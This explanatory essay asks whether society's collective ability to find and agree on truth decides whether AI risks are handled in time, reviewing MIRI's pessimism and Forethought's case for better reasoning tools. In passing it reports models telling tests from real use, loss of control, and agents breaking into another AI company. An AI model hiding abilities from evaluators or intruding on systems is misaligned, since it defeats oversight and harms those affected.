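# The case that civilizational epistemics decides whether AI risks are handled in time

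## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Civilizational epistemics is the ability of a whole society, including its institutions, experts and public, to find out what is true and agree on it. Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence care about this ability because AI systems are improving quickly, some of the harms they could cause would be hard to undo, and a society can't act against a danger it hasn't recognised. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same idea and suggest that how well humanity copes with AI may depend on how epistemically resilient its institutions are.

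The claim is that whether humanity comes through the arrival of advanced AI safely depends mainly on whether it sees the dangers, understands them and agrees on them soon enough to act, and less on whether solutions exist. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, argues that good understanding could make the difference between a deliberately chosen future and "a catastrophe we stumble into unawares".

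Almost nobody would deny some version of that. To test the claim, one first has to make it precise enough to be wrong.

### Five stages and a deadline

A society's response to a danger starts with a warning sign, which is an incident, test result or trend that should raise a careful observer's estimate of the danger. The society then goes through five stages.

1. Noticing. Somebody in a position to pass the word on sees the sign.
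2. Interpreting. People work out what the sign means, how bad the danger is and what might help against it.
3. Agreeing. Enough of the people whose cooperation the response needs come to believe the same thing about the danger.
4. Deciding. A company, a ministry, a legislature or a group of states commits itself to a measure.
5. Carrying out. The measure takes effect, with staff, money and enforcement behind it.

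The response lag is the total time that all five take. The response window is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the last point at which action can still prevent the harm. Society handles the danger in time only if the lag is shorter than the window.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes a coarser version of these stages, with three steps: identify the challenges and the strategies that could meet them, coordinate on those strategies, and implement them. The finer division helps because a society can get stuck at points that the three steps don't distinguish. For example, engineers can see a strange test result and not know what it means, or specialists can understand a danger without anyone else believing them.

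"Agreeing" here means agreeing about the facts. Two governments that both believe a danger is real may still argue for years over who should bear the burden of averting it, and that dispute belongs to the deciding stage. The exact line between agreeing and deciding is debatable, but the claim needs one, because if every failure to strike a deal counted as a failure of knowledge, the claim could never be proved wrong.

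The same danger can produce very different lags, depending on who has to respond. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so they added safeguards before releasing them. Each company went through all five stages itself, between a test and a release. Another defence against the same danger is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can simply buy the makings of a pathogen. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay whose author runs a think tank that engages policymakers on AI risk, says that people have long advocated this screening and that even the American government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but that it was still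 not mandatory. Specialists seem to have finished the first three stages for DNA screening, and the delay is in the later ones.

The window for action can close long before any harm arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about what happens if AI starts to do most research, gives several reasons. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate. Early norms become hard to change, and the last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. If a group seizes a country with the help of moderately capable AI, nobody else can later use a more capable system to restore the balance, because the group will control that system too. In each case, the last useful moment to act comes early, when the danger may still look hypothetical.

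The model simplifies a good deal. Stages overlap, and a society often falls back from the third to the second when new evidence comes in. Some responses skip agreement, as when one company acts alone. The window gets longer if a measure slows AI development and shorter if progress speeds up. A good forecast can also make the window start sooner, by making a faint trend usable as a warning sign earlier. The model measures only speed, so a society that rushes through all five stages on a wrong interpretation has a short lag but is in as much danger as before.

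### What "bottleneck" means

Here, "bottleneck" means the stage that would save the most time if it were shortened. This can be different from the slowest stage, which is what the word usually means.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that noticing takes 4 months, interpreting 6, agreeing 12, deciding 4 and carrying out 8, for a total lag of 34 months. If a determined society could halve any one stage, it would save the most time by halving agreeing, which would save 6 months, compared with 4 for carrying out. Now suppose that beliefs change slowly whatever anyone does, so agreeing can be cut only from 12 months to 10, while a standing agency with trained staff could cut carrying out from 8 months to 3. Carrying out is then the bottleneck, because shortening it saves 5 months rather than 2, even though agreeing still takes longer.

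Some delays have nothing to do with knowledge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the US approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19. A key meeting took place almost a month after the company had its trial results, possibly because the Food and Drug Administration must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. It's hard to believe that anyone at the agency doubted that Covid was dangerous. A better-informed society would have faced the same notice period unless it had changed the rule. The paper predicts that such delays will persist even when people have superintelligent AI advisers, because human brains and institutional calendars will still limit the speed of decisions.

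### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that epistemics is crucial can mean at least three things, and they slide between them.

The weak version of the claim is that epistemics matters, meaning that shortening the first three stages would gain some time in some cases. This is almost undeniable, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to work on.

In the middle version, epistemics is the largest single bottleneck, meaning that more time can be saved in noticing, interpreting or agreeing than anywhere else. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* comes close to this version. It argues that good safety practices already exist but go unused, mainly because the people who make and enforce AI policy do not believe in the problem. But "political will" covers more than belief. The essay describes four levels for a policymaker: being aware that serious people see a big problem,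 being convinced of it, actively pushing for safety, and pushing for safety even when that requires sacrifices. The last two levels are actions, which someone can decline to take despite having all the knowledge in the first two.

The strong version holds that epistemics decides the outcome: society responds in time if and only if it has good civilizational epistemics. Unlike the middle version, this requires a window long enough for society to respond with good epistemics but too short for it to respond without. With the invented numbers, halving all three epistemic stages, from a total of 22 months to 11, cuts the lag from 34 months to 23. If the window is 40 months, society would have responded in time anyway. A 10-month window is too short even with better epistemics, because deciding and carrying out alone take 12 months. Better epistemics changes the outcome only when the window is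 between 23 and 34 months.

The strong version is partly a claim about the length of the window, so someone can accept the middle version and still reject the strong one. Optimists may think the window is long enough for even a slow society to handle the risks in time, while some pessimists think it's too short for even a well-informed one. Proponents rarely commit to the strong version explicitly. Forethought calls the effect of AI on epistemics potentially one of the biggest levers for getting through a period of very fast AI progress, and Yang and colleagues say "may depend". Both wordings are stronger than the weak version but weaker than the strong one.

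### Which dangers are at stake

Three kinds of danger dominate the discussion, and they don't give warning in the same way.

Misuse means using AI to do harm, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues document that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Small harms of this kind can be warning signs of larger ones, though a first serious biological attack might not follow a smaller one.

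Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability, which would hamper the noticing stage.

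Concentration of power means a few people, a company or a state using AI to gain power that nobody else can take back. Even a dictator today depends on supporters who might desert him, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would end that dependence. Some of the people best placed to notice this danger could be the ones causing it.

### Whose knowledge counts

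"Society knows" is shorthand. Different people hold the knowledge that each stage requires, and the same gain in knowledge may matter much more in one group than in another.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, usually see test results first. Bengio and colleagues note that these companies have incentives to keep important information proprietary, so others may not see a warning sign that a developer has noticed. Outside experts do much of the work of interpreting the results, but they depend on what developers release. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, calls on policymakers to set up reporting arrangements through which frontier developers supply evidence.

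Legislators write the laws, and officials draft, interpret and enforce them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* puts the group that matters most at roughly 100 to 1,000 people worldwide, including advisers, staffers and leading journalists as well as office-holders. Its reason for including them is that a minister's view of a technical subject mostly comes from the people around them. If that's right, the agreeing stage is a much smaller task than persuading a population.

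The public plays a different part. Voters who care about a danger give politicians a reason to act on it, even if those politicians don't understand it. But an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, and most of them take no part in public discussion of it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* assigns primary responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators, and lists users and the wider public as the most vulnerable. This raises a question of fairness, because the people who can act are mostly not the people who would suffer, and better information for either group would not change that.

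Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes need a higher floor, meaning that everybody understands more, or a higher ceiling, meaning that those who already think most clearly understand more. The answer probably depends on the risk. A developer's safety team can fix a flaw that only a few dozen people understand, but an international treaty requires far more people to understand the problem.

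It also needs common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. A company that privately believes a system is dangerous may still build it if it suspects that its rivals don't share the belief, because stopping alone would only make it fall behind. Campaigners face the same problem. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes about ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed a call for red lines on AI, that drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They worried that officials would dismiss the submission if it mentioned a risk the officials doubted, so the final text named no specific risk. An official who read it would have learned that these groups wanted a shared understanding of unacceptable risks, but not which risks they had in mind.

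### Where the positions part

People who stress civilizational epistemics hold differing views. In *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of uncontrolled AI, weighs the difficulty of controlling AI against society's competence and doubts that the competence will suffice. The wider question is civilizational adequacy, meaning whether a society reliably takes the good options open to it, and poor knowledge is only one reason it might not. Forethought is more hopeful and considers better collective reasoning, partly with the help of AI itself, one of the most useful ways to prepare. Others think the problem is that evidence may arrive too slowly for even a sensible government. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice this creates between acting early on weak evidence and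 a possibly fatal wait.

Two other groups disagree with all of these. One thinks there is enough time for ordinary institutions to learn as they go. The other thinks incentives decide whether the risks are handled in time. On the incentive view, companies and states mostly understand the danger well enough and race anyway, because whoever holds back loses money or power to whoever doesn't. With more knowledge, they would understand the race better but still be unable to leave it.

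These positions rest on different factual assumptions. The most important is the length of the window, which depends on how fast AI improves. A window of many years favours the view that ordinary institutions can be trusted, while one of a few months favours the pessimists. The positions also differ on whether the noticing stage is slow at all, which is shown by how quickly developers and governments have picked up past warning signs, and on how early a trend can count as a usable sign, which the record of AI forecasts bears on. Another open question is whether disagreement among experts holds back policy or politicians merely cite it when they have other reasons to wait. It also matters how much legislators and officials understand about frontier AI, and whether those who understand more act any differently.

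## The view that civilization is not competent enough to respond in time

Pessimists about civilizational adequacy often start from an easy problem that society has failed to solve. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, described a meeting at which prominent people from science, technology, finance and politics traded ideas for improving the world. One suggested that countries copy each other's best practices. For example, if some countries get many more organ donors by treating everyone as a donor unless they opt out, others could adopt that rule. Everyone thought this was obviously a good idea and that it would never happen, so they moved on.

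Muehlhauser concluded that a civilization like this shouldn't be playing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the jobs people do. He worried most about AGI that improves itself by doing its own research.

### Difficulty and competence

To study whether society will cope, Muehlhauser would ask separately how difficult the problem is and how competent society will be when it arrives.

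He thinks the problem is very difficult. Nobody has a track record of controlling something smarter than themselves, and he compares the task to chimpanzees trying to make humans reliably do what chimpanzees want. People also tend to get things right only after dozens or hundreds of failures. With AGI they may get only a few tries, because progress could be fast and developers may be racing each other.

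Competence is harder to argue about. Muehlhauser says his pessimism comes from many loose judgements about how the world works, rather than from any single argument or trend. People use similar judgements to guess whether self-driving taxis or a Mars colony will come first. He says that he won't argue for his view in the essay, that settling the matter would take at least a book, and that he hasn't seen a thorough case for either optimism or pessimism. The essay instead proposes research, which would build on work such as a study of why the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, won wider support than the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

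He also mentions evidence against his own view. In 1950, one might have predicted that humanity lacked the competence to avoid all-out nuclear war for the next half-century, yet humanity avoided it, if only barely. He grants that there may be more urgent things to work on if society is going to handle AGI as it handled the ozone problem.

I think these cases weaken the organ-donation example a lot. Few people worry much about donation rules, so the example mostly shows what happens to a modest improvement that has no powerful champions. The prospect of nuclear war frightened presidents, but Hiroshima had also given them undeniable evidence of what the weapons do. AI might not provide evidence that clear before it's too late.

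### How a society gets stuck

Muehlhauser deliberately left open what exactly is wrong with civilization. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, tries to explain it in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. His explanation depends on distinguishing between efficiency, exploitability and adequacy.

A market is efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict the average change in its prices. The stock market comes close, because anyone who spots an overpriced share can bet against it until the price falls.

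A housing market, by contrast, can be inefficient without being exploitable. Yudkowsky imagines a town where 20,000 people wrongly believe that house prices can only go up, and they bid against each other for 10,000 houses. Professional investors know that prices will fall, but they have no way to bet against a particular house, so they can't profit from their knowledge, and it doesn't bring prices down.

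Adequacy extends the idea beyond markets, and Yudkowsky defines it relative to a cost. For instance, part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already taken every obvious chance to do so. It can be inadequate even if everyone in it is working extremely hard, because they may be competing for something other than saving lives.

Suppose scientists compete for citations and their funders compete for prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige won't happen. An altruistic scientist or funder can't rescue it alone, because each needs the other. This is why pessimists don't expect a few well-informed people in the right jobs to be enough. Yudkowsky thinks one altruist can often overcome one fault in a system, but that two faults at once are much harder to overcome.

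He traces inadequacy to three sources:

- The people who decide gain little, or even lose, by deciding well.
- The people who decide can't reliably get information that somebody else has.
- The system is stuck in a pattern that nobody can leave alone without losing out, although a better stable pattern exists. He considers this the most important source.

Yudkowsky's main example has all three. Some newborn babies can't digest food and must be fed through a vein. For decades American hospitals gave them a formula made with soybean oil, which doesn't have the same mix of fats as breast milk, and many suffered liver damage. He cites a trial on babies who already had liver damage from the soybean formula. Of the 49 who stayed on soybean oil, 18 died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 who got fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one hospital in the country could provide the better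 formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

A large trial might have settled the matter, but universities and journals reward new discoveries much more than confirmations, so a scientist had little to gain from running one. A doctor who used the unapproved formula without permission risked losing their job.

Doctors also didn't necessarily hear about the small studies that existed, and parents had no statistics for comparing hospitals. The few people who understood the problem couldn't easily get anyone's attention, because many others were promoting their own causes and listeners couldn't tell which of them to trust.

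No single institution could fix the system. If one hospital published its death rates, it would scare patients away to hospitals that published nothing. If one journal required results to be confirmed before it published them, scientists would send their best work to other journals.

Only the missing information is clearly a failure of knowledge. Of the five stages of a response, it delays noticing, interpreting and agreeing. Bad incentives mostly delay deciding and carrying out the decision. For example, a doctor who keeps quiet to save their job may know what the baby needs.

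Common knowledge could free some stuck systems but not others. Suppose every journal editor would gladly switch to a better rule if the others did too. Then they lack only common knowledge that everyone is ready, and a public pledge could be enough. But if each editor would do best by keeping the old rule while the others switched, they could know everything about each other and still be stuck. Yudkowsky is mainly interested in the first kind of system, where common knowledge could in principle do a lot of good.

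The three sources also reinforce each other. For example, doctors lacked good evidence partly because nobody had a reason to produce it. Yudkowsky still advises against simply paying for the big trial, because so many other parts of the system would remain broken. His book therefore supports pessimism about adequacy in general better than it supports the claim that epistemics is the bottleneck.

Two of his examples did eventually get a response, though shamefully late. He used to talk about infections from tubes in patients' large veins, which killed 60,000 Americans a year even though a five-item checklist could prevent at least half of them. In 2015 he found that hospitals had begun to take such precautions and that infections had fallen by 43%, so he switched to the baby formula. The Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil product in 2018.

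A late response in medicine still helps future patients, but with AI the chance to respond may be lost for good, so responding slowly could be as bad as never responding. The pessimist's case then also depends on the premise that there is little time to respond, which examples from medicine can't establish.

### Why a warning sign may not be enough

People who think it's too early to act on AGI often assume that some later event will make it clear to everyone when to act. In another 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no such event will happen, or as he put it, that there is no fire alarm for AGI. His argument starts with a psychology experiment.

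In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires, alone or in groups of three, while smoke poured into the room. A psychology textbook from Central New Mexico Community College reports that after four minutes 75% of the students who were alone had reported the smoke, compared with 12% of the groups. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it at all.

Students who were alone failed to report the smoke 25% of the time. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, all three would have stayed silent under 2% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). So about 98% of groups should have reported the smoke, but only 38% did.

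In another version, each student sat with actors told to ignore the smoke. Only one of ten students reported it, according to the researchers' account quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*. The others stayed for the full six minutes, coughing and waving the smoke away from their questionnaires.

These samples are small. Yudkowsky says he has read about a number of replications and thinks the effect is too large to be a fluke, though he doesn't rule it out. The podcast Skeptoid discusses a study that seems to point the other way. In videos of real public conflicts in three places, someone intervened about 90% of the time, and more often when more bystanders were present. I don't think this refutes the smoke experiment. A larger crowd contains more people who might step in, so the chance that somebody does can go up even if each person becomes less likely to. Yudkowsky's argument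 is also about ambiguous signs, and a fight is much less ambiguous than smoke.

His explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person privately worries but believes the others don't. Nobody in the room wants to look panicky, so they all act calm while checking how the others react. They see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong.

A fire alarm gets people to leave because everyone in the building hears it. This creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, so nobody has to be afraid of looking foolish. The alarm has this effect even though most alarms ring when there is no fire, and smoke coming from under a door is a more reliable sign.

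Yudkowsky gives several reasons why AI progress won't produce anything similar. One is that every impressive result will be open to argument. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess takes less general intelligence than many had thought. AI will tend to master first the impressive tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated, so a sceptic can always say the task turned out to be easy.

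Experts may not see AGI coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. According to Yudkowsky, AGI will almost be here by the time leading AI scientists believe it is near, because they say they will believe it when they can see how to build it with the tools they have.

He also asks the reader to imagine that everyone on Earth agreed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would feel much easier in that world, then uncertainty about when AGI will arrive isn't really what holds the reader back today.

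Yudkowsky calls the last step the law of continued failure. He argues that a society that does nothing about a danger thirty years away won't act wisely when it gets an uncertain sign that the danger is five years away, because a society capable of that would have started earlier. This seems too strong to me, because institutions can improve what they do without first becoming wise. American hospitals ignored a simple checklist for years and then began to use it, probably in part because a new law tied federal payments to reducing infections.

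### Whether people need an alarm

Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts objects in *Beyond fire alarms* that even real fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing too. She also describes a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where customers had been strangely unwilling to leave. She isn't sure how good the evidence is that they stayed for social reasons.

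Grace's examples count against the theory of common knowledge. If people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure that the others will think it's acceptable to leave. She suggests that an alarm may just give a worried person something objective to point to if anyone questions their judgement.

More importantly, she thinks people usually respond to dangers without any alarm. Evidence builds, people discuss it, and a few brave people speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to join them. The fear of looking scared slows this process but doesn't stop it. She concludes that each person should try to correct for that fear in their own judgement and look for ways to reduce its effect on public discussion.

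I think the claim that there will be no fire alarm for AGI still holds. If alarms are rare even for ordinary dangers, we have more reason not to expect one for AGI. But Grace does weaken the inference that without an alarm there will be no response. She expects agreement to take longer than it should, while Yudkowsky expects it not to come in time. Which of them is right depends on how much time there is to respond, and we can't determine that from a six-minute experiment.

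The events of 2026 give some support to both Yudkowsky and Grace. Yudkowsky had predicted that when AGI was missing only its last piece, the heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles about how silly it is to fear the destruction of all life. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic head Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI head Sam Altman agreed with him. The leaders of two frontier developers can therefore now publicly call for a slower pace, which is roughly how Grace says concern spreads.

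It still isn't common knowledge that action is due. The Associated Press reported in the same month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Yudkowsky's defenders could also point out that he allowed for people becoming more willing to speak up very shortly before the end. But then both silence and open concern fit his view, so neither tells us much about whether he's right.

### Why many of them want a halt

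*Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a 2022 post, gives people who think civilization is incompetent a reason to hesitate before trying to improve it, because a partial improvement might increase the danger before further improvement reduces it. The post argues that cheaper housing in technology hubs, more skilled immigration and cheaper energy are sensible policies but would also speed up AI research. People should therefore not support these policies if they believe that the lost time hurts safety more than any extra safety research helps, and that the risk from AI outweighs everything else. The post considers the replies that such policies may have little effect on when AGI arrives, that stagnation has dangers of its own, and that a society good enough to get growth right may also be good enough to get AI right. Its author finds these replies weak but the conclusion distasteful.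 All the examples concern growth, so the argument extends to better public knowledge only if that also speeds up AI, for example because governments that understand the technology invest more in it.

The pessimists' advice has changed since 2014. Muehlhauser then advised starting earlier on AI risk, and spending more on it, than on problems our civilization is better suited to solve. He wanted more work on the theory of safe AI, which by his count had fewer than five full-time researchers in the world. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call for an international ban on developing superhuman AI. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training, track the chips used for it and prohibit research towards superintelligence.

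This view can easily lead someone to support a halt to AI development. Reforming institutions takes years, and if there is little time, the reforms will come too late. A halt also seems to require less wisdom than careful development, in which society has to judge one system after another correctly, with little chance to recover from a serious mistake. Governments would have to make one big decision to halt and then enforce it. They would need to believe that the danger is real, but they wouldn't need to know which safety method works. If the halt held, it would also allow more time, so slower improvements to institutions could still matter.

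A worldwide halt is much harder than copying another country's organ-donation rule, because rival governments would have to agree to it, check on each other and keep it up for years. If civilization is as incompetent as the pessimists say, it seems unlikely to manage this.

They can answer that governments have done surprisingly well when leaders feared for their own lives, as with nuclear war. I think that is a reasonable answer, but they concede a lot by giving it. If fear can get such poor institutions to do something so difficult, a great deal depends on whether leaders come to believe in the danger in time, and therefore on the agreeing stage.

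## The view that better collective reasoning is the most useful preparation

If so much depends on what leaders believe, it makes sense to improve how they and the people around them find out what is true. Several researchers at Forethought favour this approach. They expect advanced AI to bring many dangers in quick succession, and they think better reasoning would help with all of them, including those nobody has thought of yet.

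### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that advanced AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster than the amount humans can do. AI's growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share, but once it contributes as much as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's own rate.

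To illustrate this pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

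Human thought and conversation don't speed up with technology, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, people would also think ten times as fast, and history would take the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a world where technology takes its usual hundred years to develop, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would then have a tenth of the usual time to understand new inventions.

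Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course. This is only one participant's judgement, but it's telling because everyone in the room already knew how dangerous the situation was and still needed the extra days to interpret what the other side was doing and compare their options.

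### Why general improvements gain value

MacAskill and Moorhouse call developments that force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions "grand challenges". Besides the dangers already described, their examples include the questions of what rights to give AI systems that may be conscious and who may claim resources in space. In a compressed century, a society would face many such questions at once, with less chance to learn from its mistakes on one before deciding the next.

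It also couldn't prepare for each one separately, because many would come as a surprise. Someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next hundred years would still have missed many of the most important developments. Nobody can draft a treaty about a technology nobody has imagined, but a government with good forecasters and well-informed advisers would be better placed to deal with whatever appeared. This is the main reason MacAskill and Moorhouse think improving decision-making in general is especially promising.

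A small general improvement in decision-making could help as much as completely solving one problem. Suppose a hypothetical society faces ten independent decisions and has a 10% chance of getting each one disastrously wrong. Its chance of getting all ten right is 35% (0.9^10). Completely removing one of the dangers would raise that chance to 39%, and so would lowering the chance of a mistake on every decision from 10% to 9%.

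The advantage of improving collective reasoning shrinks if one danger is much bigger than the others. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI will very probably kill everyone should mostly work on preventing that, as MIRI does. The case for general improvements is therefore strongest for people who think the risk is spread over many decisions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some problems to arrive before a superintelligent AI can help with them, though they think it makes sense to leave others, such as searching for new drugs, until it can. AI may be able to disrupt public debate, for instance, before it's good enough to help govern the disruption. Leaders will also depend partly on what they already know, and may not have time to learn the background once events are moving quickly.

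Some of the preparations they propose are mundane. When they wrote, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the most powerful publicly available AI models, so governments could change their purchasing and confidentiality rules and start training staff. Governments could also agree in advance on what will count as the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, each advance might look too modest to justify a response. Such an agreement would be an attempt to create the fire alarm that Yudkowsky says AI progress won't provide. It would work only if outsiders could check the measurement, since AI companies would hold most of the data.

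MacAskill and Moorhouse also make proposals that have little to do with knowledge, such as helping more responsible people into positions of power, paying government experts better and slowing the intelligence explosion if possible. Their argument therefore supports better decision-making as a whole, of which better reasoning is only one part.

### What AI could do to public reasoning

Very advanced AI would also change how people reason, alone and together. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "epistemic disruption". They expect the overall effect to be positive but describe several ways it could go wrong.

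AI could give anyone an army of skilled lobbyists and advertisers, even for a wildly false claim. The money exists, since the world spends perhaps $10 billion a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. People might protect themselves by distrusting every argument, which would lead them to believe fewer lies but also to ignore good advice. If AI made a discovery that should change everyone's plans, institutions might dismiss it because they distrust machine arguments or benefit from the old way of doing things. Society would then have noticed and interpreted a danger correctly but failed at the agreeing stage.

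AI could check facts and arguments much faster than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggests that the model succeeded mainly because it supplied relevant facts, which is encouraging, since it means people responded to evidence. But the experimenters chose a good aim for the model, and someone else could use a similar system to spread conspiracy theories.

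They also assume that users in a competitive market will prefer honest and reliable AI, which would give companies a reason to supply it. This is doubtful, because people like accurate answers but also like to hear that they're right, and a company can make money from either preference.

### Building protective tools sooner

If AI can both help and harm, the order in which its abilities arrive becomes important. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make this point in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*. They are concerned with existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and they match a group of AI tools to each of their three steps for dealing with such risks:

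- To identify challenges and strategies, people could use AI for forecasting, fact-checking and philosophy.
- To coordinate, they could use AI to negotiate agreements and verify treaties. An AI arms inspector, for example, might be able to examine a secret site without leaking what it found.
- To implement a strategy, they could use AI to do safety research, protect computer systems or detect new diseases.

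Companies will build many useful tools anyway, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect anyone to bring an important one forward by decades. Extra work may bring the most obviously profitable tools forward by only weeks or months, but tools that are less profitable or harder to imagine by many months or even years.

A few months could change which of two abilities arrives first. Suppose that in 24 months AI will be able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but an AI system that can detect an outbreak early enough to contain it won't be ready for 27 months. The world will be exposed for three months. If extra work makes the detection system ready four months sooner, it will arrive one month before the threat. In practice, one month might be too short, because laboratories and hospitals would still have to start using the system. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt similarly argue that a protective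 ability has to arrive early enough for people to build other things on it.

They suggest several ways to speed up a tool's development. Researchers could collect the data it needs, such as records of past mistakes for a system that helps people avoid new ones. They could design tests that score AI systems on a neglected task, because developers tend to improve what they can measure. They could also persuade companies to devote computing power to the tool, or help institutions prepare to adopt it.

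Much of this work doesn't need consensus. Delaying a dangerous ability may require every leading developer to hold back, but a single team can build a better forecasting system. Many teams can also work in parallel, whereas political campaigners often compete for the attention of the same few people. This is an advantage for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's account of stuck systems, in which nobody can do much alone.

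But it applies much more to building a tool than to getting people to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet they choose advisers largely based on personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. A leader who ignores good human forecasters may well ignore a good AI forecaster too.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2025 that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on such tools immediately, and they thought the right share could later exceed half. Both figures are their rough judgements. The 30% covers all three groups of tools, including automated safety research, so we can't infer from it what share of people they would assign to better reasoning alone.

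The best use of that effort may change as AI improves. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that once AI does much of research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. If this is right, many of today's prototypes will soon be obsolete, and preparing governments to adopt their successors may be more useful than building more of them.

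### Whether early gains and losses reinforce themselves

A few months could also matter if, as Forethought argued in 2026, improvements in a society's reasoning tend to lead to further improvements, and damage to further damage. People with good information can recognise which new sources and tools deserve their trust, while people with bad information are more likely to choose badly again. Forethought sees the Scientific Revolution as an example of improvements building on each other, and cults that separate their members from doubting friends and relatives as an example of damage doing the same.

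AI could strengthen both patterns. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. The first widely used systems will also shape what people expect from AI, and those expectations will affect what companies can sell later.

Some forces tend to keep public reasoning from getting much better or much worse. Deceiving a population takes sustained work, and a government that lies more and more may provoke opposition and run out of willing helpers. Societies also adapt. Deceivers get subtler when the public gets better at spotting deception, and people who lose trust in their sources invent new ways to check claims. Forethought worries that AI will weaken these forces, because automated systems can replace reluctant helpers and AI changes people's surroundings much faster than they can adapt. It therefore thinks there's a decent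 chance that public reasoning becomes far better or far worse than it has ever been.

In the good future Forethought imagines, anyone can easily check where a claim came from, people rarely gain by lying, and governments make subtler decisions much faster than they do now. In the bad one, people withdraw into information bubbles run by AI and almost never encounter an outside view. Powerful companies and states can easily distract the public, but their own AI systems learn from the same polluted information.

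This argument makes extreme outcomes plausible, but it doesn't show that they're likely, because nobody has measured whether the reinforcing forces are stronger than the correcting ones. The historical examples are also mixed. Forethought mentions that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used propaganda to distort what people believed, but neither state lasted, although it took a world war to end Nazi Germany. Developers can also choose their training data, which gives them a chance to stop errors from spreading to new models.

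Forethought acknowledges several open questions. It suspects that extremely bad reasoning might be easier to reach than extremely good reasoning, because institutions may be too slow to stop people from drifting into bubbles. It doesn't know whether powerful people would believe their own propaganda or keep accurate information for themselves. It expects AI systems' reasoning to matter increasingly as they take over important work, but the 2026 article covers only human reasoning.

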